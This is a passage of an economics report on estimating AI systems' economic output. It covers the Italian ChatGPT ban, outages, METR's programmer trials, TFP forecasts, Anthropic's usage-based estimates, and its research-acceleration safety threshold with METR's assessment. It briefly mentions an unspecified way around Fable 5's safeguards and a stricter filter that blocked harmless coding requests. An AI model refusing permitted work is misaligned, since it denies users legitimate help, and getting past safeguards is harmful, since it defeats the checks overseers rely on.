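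A regulator worried about dependence on one company therefore needs to know how much spare capacity that company's rivals have. Bank supervisors use the volume of business a bank handles to judge how easily it could be replaced. By that measure, the AI system would count as a $10 billion system.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and OpenAI restored access late that month. Because the ban was sudden and applied to only one country, economists could compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries. They used records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to measure how much more activity changed in Italy.

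*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no clear overall effect. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found a moderate drop.

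| Study | GitHub users, all countries | Compared with | Period | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 working days before and 2 after | software releases down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before and 4 after | no clear change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | coding activity down 6.4% |

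The 50% figure is the least reliable. It covers only users who listed an organization on their profile, and it counts releases, meaning finished versions of a program. Only 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, so an estimated drop of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 50%. The 2023 study found no clear change in the same users' total activity.

The 2024 study does not rule out a small loss. It measured the chance that a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, which averaged 23%. The margin of error for the estimated change runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. In one clearly negative result, Italian users became less likely to close issues (reports of bugs or other tasks), by about a third of the average rate.

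Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short because programmers design, write and test software over weeks. That is a good reason to prefer their 6.4% estimate for a lasting loss. But a longer period leaves more time for something else to change in Italy, and only one country had a ban.

The studies disagree most about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' productivity fell most when they lost ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days without it, and that project owners accepted more of their changes. They suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting beginners or giving them wrong answers they couldn't spot. But they counted anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, which would include a veteran programmer with a new account.

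None of these studies measured output without any AI. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and many seem to have reached ChatGPT anyway. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban. The 6.4% loss is therefore more comparable to the example's $0.7 billion figure than to its $4 billion one. It is also an average over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the programmers had been using ChatGPT and only they lost output, their average loss was about 19%.

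Investors seem to have expected a much larger effect. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. Lost output during the ban can't explain a gap that large. If a company is worth 15 years of profit, losing a month's profit lowers its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or wider restrictions on AI, and some of the gap may have had other causes.

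### What a short outage can show

Technical failures provide more natural experiments, because they are rarely related to what users are working on that day. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that investors traded fewer shares when ChatGPT was down. SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin work, reports that trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it.

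This is good evidence that investors relied on ChatGPT, but trading volume isn't output. An investor who waits until the afternoon to buy a share may have lost nothing. *Generative AI and Asset Management* also uses ChatGPT outages, to test whether AI helps hedge funds earn higher returns. Even if AI does raise returns, part of one fund's gain may be another investor's loss, so the extra return can't be counted as extra output.

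Reports about programmers are more dramatic and contain less data. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* repeats a startup founder's claim about an outage in February 2026, but the founder had not measured anyone's productivity. According to Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, many programmers did other work while Claude was down. Someone who counted only their code would see output collapse and would miss that other work.

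Even careful measurements of the output lost in an outage can be too high or too low as estimates of the loss from permanent withdrawal. Suppose a law firm finishes 10 cases a day with its AI system, 6 without AI and 9.5 with the next-best system, which takes two days to set up. After a one-day outage, its lawyers work late to catch up.

| Cases finished | One-day outage | Permanent withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
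| Day 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Day 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Day 3 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Each later day | 10 | 9.5 |

Measured output falls by 40% on day 1 of the outage but shows no loss over all three days, because the lawyers only postponed the work. The lasting loss from a permanent withdrawal would be 5%. The day 1 estimate is too high because the firm had no time to switch, and the three-day estimate is too low because the lawyers could not postpone work forever.

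Some losses may also build up too slowly to show during a short outage. For a few hours, a firm can rely on work it has already finished and on what its staff have learned from the system. If a law firm has stopped training junior lawyers because the system does their work, the resulting shortage of experienced lawyers may take years to appear.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the U.S. government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said its understanding was that the government acted because officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic,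 *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The programmer Simon Willison was sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute that evening. He recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, with an error message that included instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8 (Willison 2026). Anthropic's other models kept working.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organizations, but its letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been unavailable for a little under 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds this down to two weeks.

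Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the output lost. Neither of Anthropic's two statements includes a figure. In the first, Anthropic apologizes for the disruption and describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which measures reach rather than output. The technology site ServeTheHome reported that one of its development projects stopped because Opus was much less accurate at the task. The next-best system was a poor substitute for that project, but one project isn't enough to estimate the average loss.

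The average loss was probably small compared with what AI as a whole contributes, because Opus 4.8 was available immediately and few companies could have reorganized around Fable 5 in the three days they had it. The loss would have been greater on difficult work. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of a task, and Fable 5 fully automated nearly twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as Opus 4.8.

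Some of the difficult work could wait. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 in early testing to make a change throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A company planning a similar job for June 13 would have finished sooner by waiting for Fable 5 to return than by starting manually, so it would have lost less than three weeks to delay rather than two months of a team's work. But nobody knew in advance how long the suspension would last.

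Some customers may also have had fewer alternatives than usual. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. If governments restrict the strongest systems at the same time, each system's removal value understates the loss, as in the example with three rivals.

This suspension would be harder to study than the Italian ban. It applied worldwide, so there is no unaffected country for comparison. Fable 5 also came back with a stricter filter that blocked more harmless coding requests, so comparing June with July would not separate the effect of the model's return from the effect of the filter. Researchers could compare companies that used Fable 5 heavily in its first three days with companies that used a rival. But companies that adopt a new model that quickly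 are unusual, and the usage records belong to Anthropic, the cloud companies that sell its models and their customers.

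## Can experiments and usage records be scaled up to an output figure?

Companies and governments rarely withdraw a widely used AI system, so researchers more often study what happens when people gain access to one. They run experiments or examine usage records, and economists then scale the results up to a whole economy. An experiment can be quite accurate about the tasks it covers, but the scaling is much less certain. Two well-known forecasts that use the same formula differ by a factor of ten.

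### What a trial measures

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who gets an AI tool or which tasks people may use it for. This makes the groups with and without the tool similar on average, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the tool. The result applies to that tool, those people and those tasks, with the rest of the firm unchanged.

The last condition matters a lot for the law firm in the earlier example. A perfect trial of its AI service would measure a gain of 20% (from 100 cases to 120) if run under the old document review, and 82% (from 110 to 200) if run after the reorganization. Neither result would show how much the reorganization contributed, or how far fees would fall if every law firm bought the same service.

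*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, was one of the first large workplace studies and covered 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The researchers compared agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it, because access was not assigned at random. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The 15% average therefore depends partly on how many beginners the company employed. The assistant also predated ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

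METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to make them faster, Fortune reported, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. This result is also out of date, because coding tools have improved a lot since then.

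### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the original study. METR (2026) published the results in February and gave reasons to consider them unreliable.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
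| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have slowed the returning programmers down at first and sped them up later, although neither of the later results rules out zero effect. The bigger problem is that the trial left out some programmers and tasks. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

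One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, including three of this kind. The other seven each take nine hours with AI and ten without it.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary tasks | 70 | 63 | 10% |
| Three tasks that suit AI | 60 | 6 | 90% |
| **All ten** | **130** | **69** | **47%** |

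If the programmer submits only the seven ordinary tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10% when the true saving is 47%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

But 47% could be too high as a measure of extra output. Without AI, the programmer might never have spent 60 hours on those three tasks, because they weren't worth that much time. Some participants told METR that they now chose different kinds of work to suit the tools. They would have done different tasks without AI, so comparing hours on the same tasks doesn't measure their extra output.

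METR is considering other designs, each with a drawback. Paying more for a shorter trial might persuade people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but the tasks would no longer be their real work. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from withholding tasks, but even more people would refuse to join. Some programmers also run several AI agents at once and do something else while they wait, so they can't easily report how long one task took.

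These difficulties will probably grow, because the people who rely on AI most are the first to refuse to work without it. Researchers then lose the comparison group for the users whose dependence a regulator would most want to measure.

### From written code to released software

Even a correct figure for time saved on a task doesn't show how much more a firm produces. Software is a good field for studying the difference because programmers leave a record at every stage. They save small changes, called commits, bundle them into pull requests for colleagues to review, and later publish releases.

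*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Hiring doesn't explain the rise, since the 246 developers active in both periods also more than doubled their monthly pull requests. The company didn't later reverse a larger share of the changes. An increase in that share would have suggested that people were submitting bad code to meet the target.

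He and colleagues link most of the gain to how much each developer had used AI, but they are cautious about the size of that link because it is an association. Pull requests are also an awkward unit of output, because developers who are rewarded for the number of pull requests can meet the target by splitting one change into two.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several stages at once, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, rather than with a current non-user, because many apparent non-users may be using AI privately. The estimates below cover adopters of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

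| Stage | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Adoption was not random, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a big project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and by confirming that adopters and their matches had been on similar paths before adoption. The choice of comparison group also does not easily explain the sharp decline from one stage to the next, because the group is the same at every stage.

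They attribute the decline to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. To describe how well AI's work can replace human work, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, the two would be needed in fixed proportions, and at one, they would combine as in the earlier Cobb-Douglas example. A simplified case with one stage and equal weights shows how strict a limit 0.25 is:

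output = [0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × review⁻³]^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would do no more, so any further increase requires more review.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use. An output figure for a coding assistant could therefore be 180%, 30% or about zero, depending on which stage of the process someone measures.

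### Multiplying up to the whole economy

To get from tasks to a national figure, economists usually use a theorem about total factor productivity (TFP) that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If the cost of a task falls slightly, TFP rises by the percentage fall multiplied by the task's share of GDP. For example, if contract review makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

Applied to AI, this becomes a product of four numbers:

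TFP gain ≈ share of tasks AI can affect × share of those actually done with AI × cost saving × labor's share of costs

The last number is there because AI mainly saves labor, which is only part of what a task costs.

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu used this formula to predict a very small effect, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it to predict one ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to both predictions alongside those in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute. The 2026 paper presents three scenarios for 2030, labeled modest, substantial and extreme, and doesn't assign them probabilities.

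| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Product of the four** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **0.7%** | **3.2%** | **14.4%** |
| Years to get there | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
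| **Extra TFP growth per year, in points** | **0.07** | **0.68** | **0.12** | **0.51** | **2.10** |

The savings in the three scenarios are expressed as logarithms and equal cost reductions of about 26%, 36% and 55%. The yearly rates come from the full model, which gives slightly lower totals than the simple product.

Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the tasks AI can affect is 3.0 times Acemoglu's. Their share of tasks worth automating is 2.2 times his, their cost saving 1.5 times and their labor share 1.07 times. Multiplied together, these differences produce the tenfold gap, though none of them looks outrageous by itself.

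Trials provide evidence on only one of these inputs, the cost saving. Acemoglu's 27% is an average from two early experiments on AI at work, including the customer-support study. If Aghion and Bunel had also used 27%, their forecast would have dropped from 0.68 points a year to 0.46, still about seven times Acemoglu's. Better trials would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement, which is mainly about how many tasks AI can do and how many of those tasks firms will give it.

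Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms still use AI little or not at all. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people use it for about a tenth of the work within those tasks. With the cost savings they assume for 2026, the formula gives a total TFP gain so far of 0.25% to 0.4%. A gain that small, spread over a few years, would be nearly impossible to find in productivity statistics. It also fits all three scenarios, which barely differ before 2027.

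The Congressional Budget Office's forecast is closer to Acemoglu's. It adds 0.1 points a year to TFP growth for AI over the next decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* Their own scenarios add another 0.5 or 1 point. They also explain why growth might hardly change. American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Gains from each new technology may have replaced the fading gains from an older one. If AI does the same, it could contribute 0.7 points a year without raising the growth rate.

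Some economists apply this kind of analysis to a single occupation. In *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate AI's effect on the economy through software engineering. That estimate depends on the stage of production at which output is measured as much as on anything in the table. If software development makes up 2% of GDP and we treat the rise in output per developer as a fall in cost, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 2.1% using the 180% increase in commits, but 0.5% using the 30% increase in releases.

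### When the formula breaks down

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) how inaccurate it can be for large ones. The theorem uses only a task's initial share of spending, but that share changes as the task's cost changes. Electricity, a standard example, accounts for a few percent of spending, but an economy that lost all of it would lose far more than a few percent of its output.

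The table below is for a task that makes up 10% of spending. The last column assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between this task and the rest of the economy, the value Korinek and colleagues use.

| Change in the task's cost | Change in output by the simple formula | Change in output when tasks need each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1% cheaper | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| Five times cheaper | +17% | +12% |
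| Free | no limit | +23% |
| Five times as expensive | −15% | −21% |

When tasks depend on each other, the formula overstates large gains and understates large losses. A forecast of what an economy gains by adopting AI therefore can't be used to estimate what it would lose if AI suddenly disappeared. For gains, the error can be fairly small. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the simple product is 14.4% and the full model gives 13.4%.

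The theorem also assumes, as Fogel did for railroads, that firms already use the right amount of every input. If many firms today are too small because they can't borrow, and AI helps them grow, the formula would miss part of the gain. The formula counts only existing tasks that get cheaper, so it leaves out new products.

### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

The most direct attempt to work from one company's records is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Anthropic took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user had actually spent. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken an average of about 1.4 hours without AI, and that using AI saved about 80% of the time on average.

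Anthropic tested the estimates in two ways. When it reworded the question, Claude's answers stayed much the same, with correlations of around 0.9, which shows that the estimates are consistent but not that they are accurate. The harder test used 1,000 software tasks for which programmers had recorded their real working time. Claude's ranking of the tasks by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.50 for the programmers' own forecasts. That is a respectable result given that Claude had only a title and a short description of each task. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and the test covered only one occupation. It also didn't check estimates of the time people spend when they use AI, which are the other half of the calculation.

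To scale up, Anthropic matched the conversations to a government list of the tasks in each occupation. Claude then estimated how workers divide their week among those tasks. It estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic weighted each time saving by the hours spent on the task and by the occupation's share of American wages, and assumed no saving on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. This gave an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year for ten years, or about 1.1 points of total factor productivity growth. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain.

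The calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts Claude or similar systems within those ten years. Anthropic says this isn't a prediction. The formula is a product, so lower adoption reduces the result proportionally. If people used AI for only 40% of the work in question, the result would fall from 1.8 to about 0.7.

Anthropic couldn't see what people did after they closed the chat. If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 with Claude, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends 18 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the saving drops to 50%. In the logarithms the formula uses, the gain shrinks by more than half, from 1.61 to 0.69. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. A teacher who uses it for the lesson plans that suit it best may save 90% of the time on those, but the calculation applies the typical saving to every lesson plan in the country.

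Other omissions make the figure too low. Anthropic assumed AI's abilities would stay at their 2025 level for ten years, and left out gains from faster scientific research and from reorganizing firms around AI.

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and with data from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. It also changed some of the assumptions.

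| Calculation | Extra labor productivity growth per year, in points |
|---|---|
| Tasks that appear at least 200 times in the sample | 1.8 |
| Tasks that appear at least 15 times | about 5 |
| Savings reduced to allow for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Slow tasks hold up the rest of a job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both of these reductions | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Workers can shift toward the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2 to 2.6 |

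All the calculations except the one in the second row use the cutoff of 200. Anthropic chose that cutoff because it reproduces the earlier 1.8, so the match isn't independent confirmation of the first estimate. The choice is defensible because the smaller sample's cutoff was similar in percentage terms. But the same conversations can support any figure from 0.6 to about 5, and most of that range comes from decisions that can't be settled from usage records.

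In March 2026, Anthropic reported that people with more experience of Claude attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. Part of the gain therefore depends on skill that users have built up, so it is a joint product of the user and the system. In its June report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not been able to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and presented the first results of a survey meant to help fill that gap.

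The September paper by Korinek and colleagues makes the most telling revision to the original estimate. Peter McCrory worked on both. The paper assumes a gain per use of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms across its three scenarios for mid-2026, about a quarter of the 1.6 estimated from conversations. It bases the lower figure on field trials and evidence from leading firms. Anthropic's own economists therefore put more weight on the trials than on Claude's estimates.

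None of these figures is an estimate of what Claude alone contributes, because Anthropic compared Claude with no AI and then assumed that everyone uses Claude or something like it. To get a figure for one system, someone would have to continue the calculation. Suppose people have a million work conversations with Claude, each replacing about $55 of labor, the average in Anthropic's first study.

| Step | Remaining value |
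|---|---|
| Labor the tasks would have needed | $55 million |
| Subtract the users' own time (20%) | $44 million |
| Count only successful tasks (two thirds) | $29 million |
| Subtract what a rival system would have saved (assumed to be 90%) | $2.9 million |

Anthropic has estimates for the first three rows. The last row reduces the answer far more than the others do, but Anthropic's records contain no information about it because they cover only what people did with Claude.

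### Work with a known price

Benchmarks can help with that missing comparison, since testers can give several systems the same work. The most relevant is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, for which clients had paid professionals over $140,000 in total. Evaluators compare each AI-made result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

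This avoids METR's problem with the comparison group, because the professionals have already done the work and nobody has to be persuaded to give up AI for the test. The prices are also real, whereas Anthropic had to infer the value of a conversation from estimated hours and average wages.

In October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, about half of what Fable 5.2 could do was beyond the other two systems. This comparison is much closer to a removal value than anything in the usage records, although the gap can close as soon as a competitor releases a better model.

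The index is still far from an output figure. It measures what a system can do when someone asks, so a model that its developer never releases would get the same score as one with a million customers. An attempt that completes nine tenths of a project counts as a failure, even if a designer could finish the rest in an hour. The projects also leave out most jobs that involve working with colleagues or clients over a long period. Federal Reserve staff (2026) note more generally that good benchmark results don't necessarily mean a system can complete tasks on the job.

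Past prices are a poor guide to future value. If a client paid a designer $600 for a floor plan, and an AI system can now produce an equally good one for $5, competition will push the price toward $5. Multiplying the number of projects a system can complete by the old prices would greatly overstate its revenue, just as valuing today's AI services at 2023 prices would overstate theirs.

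## What happened when Anthropic had to measure its models' contribution to research?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, includes a safety threshold that depends on attribution. In 2026, the company had to decide several times whether its models had crossed it. The threshold concerns the pace of AI research, not value added, so whether a model crosses it doesn't depend on how much money the model earns.

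### A threshold for a feedback loop

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, gave two ways a model could cross the threshold. One was being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other was automating AI research enough to dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

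Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. It wants the threshold to take effect early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. It therefore counts only AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up caused by AI and not by more staff, computing power or other factors. If Anthropic doubled its staff or rented far more chips, its models would probably improve faster, and a threshold based on the overall pace would take effect even if there were no loop.

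Anthropic still starts from the overall pace of progress. It reasons that if progress hasn't sped up at all, AI can't have sped it up. This holds only if nothing else has slowed progress. Suppose researchers were running out of easy ideas, so that progress without AI would have dropped to 70% of its old pace, and AI raised it by 43%. The overall pace would be about the same as before, and Anthropic's check would miss a large contribution.

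*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a different test in the version of the policy in effect since July 2026. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, the nonprofit that ran the programmer trials, but wrote the essay independently. The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if the doubling can plausibly be attributed to AI.

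The two versions can give different answers. Suppose progress is 2.1 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase. AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.88 times the old one, so it would not have caused a doubling. But the overall pace has more than doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason, so the model would cross the July threshold.

### The Mythos Preview decision

Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. By April, it had two signs that the model might have crossed the threshold. Scores on its combined index of benchmark results were rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the analysis. Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

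One of its reasons was that the gains came from factors other than AI-accelerated research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offers some support for this, with two possible explanations that don't involve AI doing research. Anthropic may have used more training compute than its earlier trend would predict, which would fit leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models. Anthropic may also tune its models to its own benchmarks, in which case the jump was smaller than it looked. But it is hard for anyone outside the company to check what caused the gains.

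Anthropic also argued that making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Cotra's essay gives a way to estimate the difference. AI models improve because developers use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments.

Suppose a company's models improve by 100 points a year, half from more training compute and half from better methods, and that labor and experiments matter equally, as in a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.5. Making researchers four times as fast then doubles the progress from methods, because 4^0.5 is 2.

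| Speed of researchers | Points from methods | Points from training compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 times as fast | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 9 times as fast | 150 | 50 | 200 |

On these assumptions, a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by half, and doubling the pace takes a ninefold gain. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the doubled pace takes even more. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic would now need a tenfold gain. But if all of the progress came from better methods, a fourfold gain would be enough to double the pace.

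The fourfold figure is doubtful. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research takes the figure to mean that Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI systems or lose them in exchange for staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely. Code output doesn't settle the question either. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

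METR (2026) had already criticized a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If staff overestimated their gains in April too, Anthropic's conclusion about the doubling is more secure.

A further reason was that Mythos Preview still fell short of Anthropic's researchers. The company could no longer show this with its automated research tasks, because the model beat the top human thresholds on all of them. In one task, making a program run faster, Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Anthropic therefore relied more on examples of the model's mistakes and the opinions of its staff, and acknowledged that such judgments are subjective.

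Later tests support this part of the decision. When METR (2026) evaluated the newer Mythos 5 in June, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But these findings only address whether AI can replace researchers. AI could double the pace of research without replacing any researchers, and METR had criticized the February report for overlooking large speed-ups that fall short of full automation.

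Finally, Anthropic's staff built Mythos Preview with the help of older systems, such as Claude Opus 4.6, so its benchmark scores can reflect at most what those systems contributed. Any help from Mythos Preview itself would show up in its successors' scores. This is a good reason not to credit Mythos Preview with the steeper benchmark trend, but it doesn't suggest that the model was below the threshold, because the trend would have looked the same in April however much the model was about to speed up research.

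### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

By the autumn, researchers could study some of those successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up one company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

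Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work.

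METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny gives the main estimates:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
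|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty within one method of analysis. The wider range comes from changing the method, and its lower end is close to no acceleration. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

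METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, which would mean the acceleration was smaller than 1.9. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading but leave the 1.9 estimate largely intact.

The shape of the trend matters too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replotted METR's data and found that it also fits well with a one-time jump at the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. The current trend is about 29 points a year, so the old pace was about 15. A jump of 4.5 points plus 24.5 points of steady progress would also produce 29 points in the first year, but without another jump, the second year's gain would be 24.5.

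Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single step up with Mythos and no lasting acceleration. The released models alone would fit that pattern. Adding the unreleased ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in the post, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

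### How much of the acceleration came from AI

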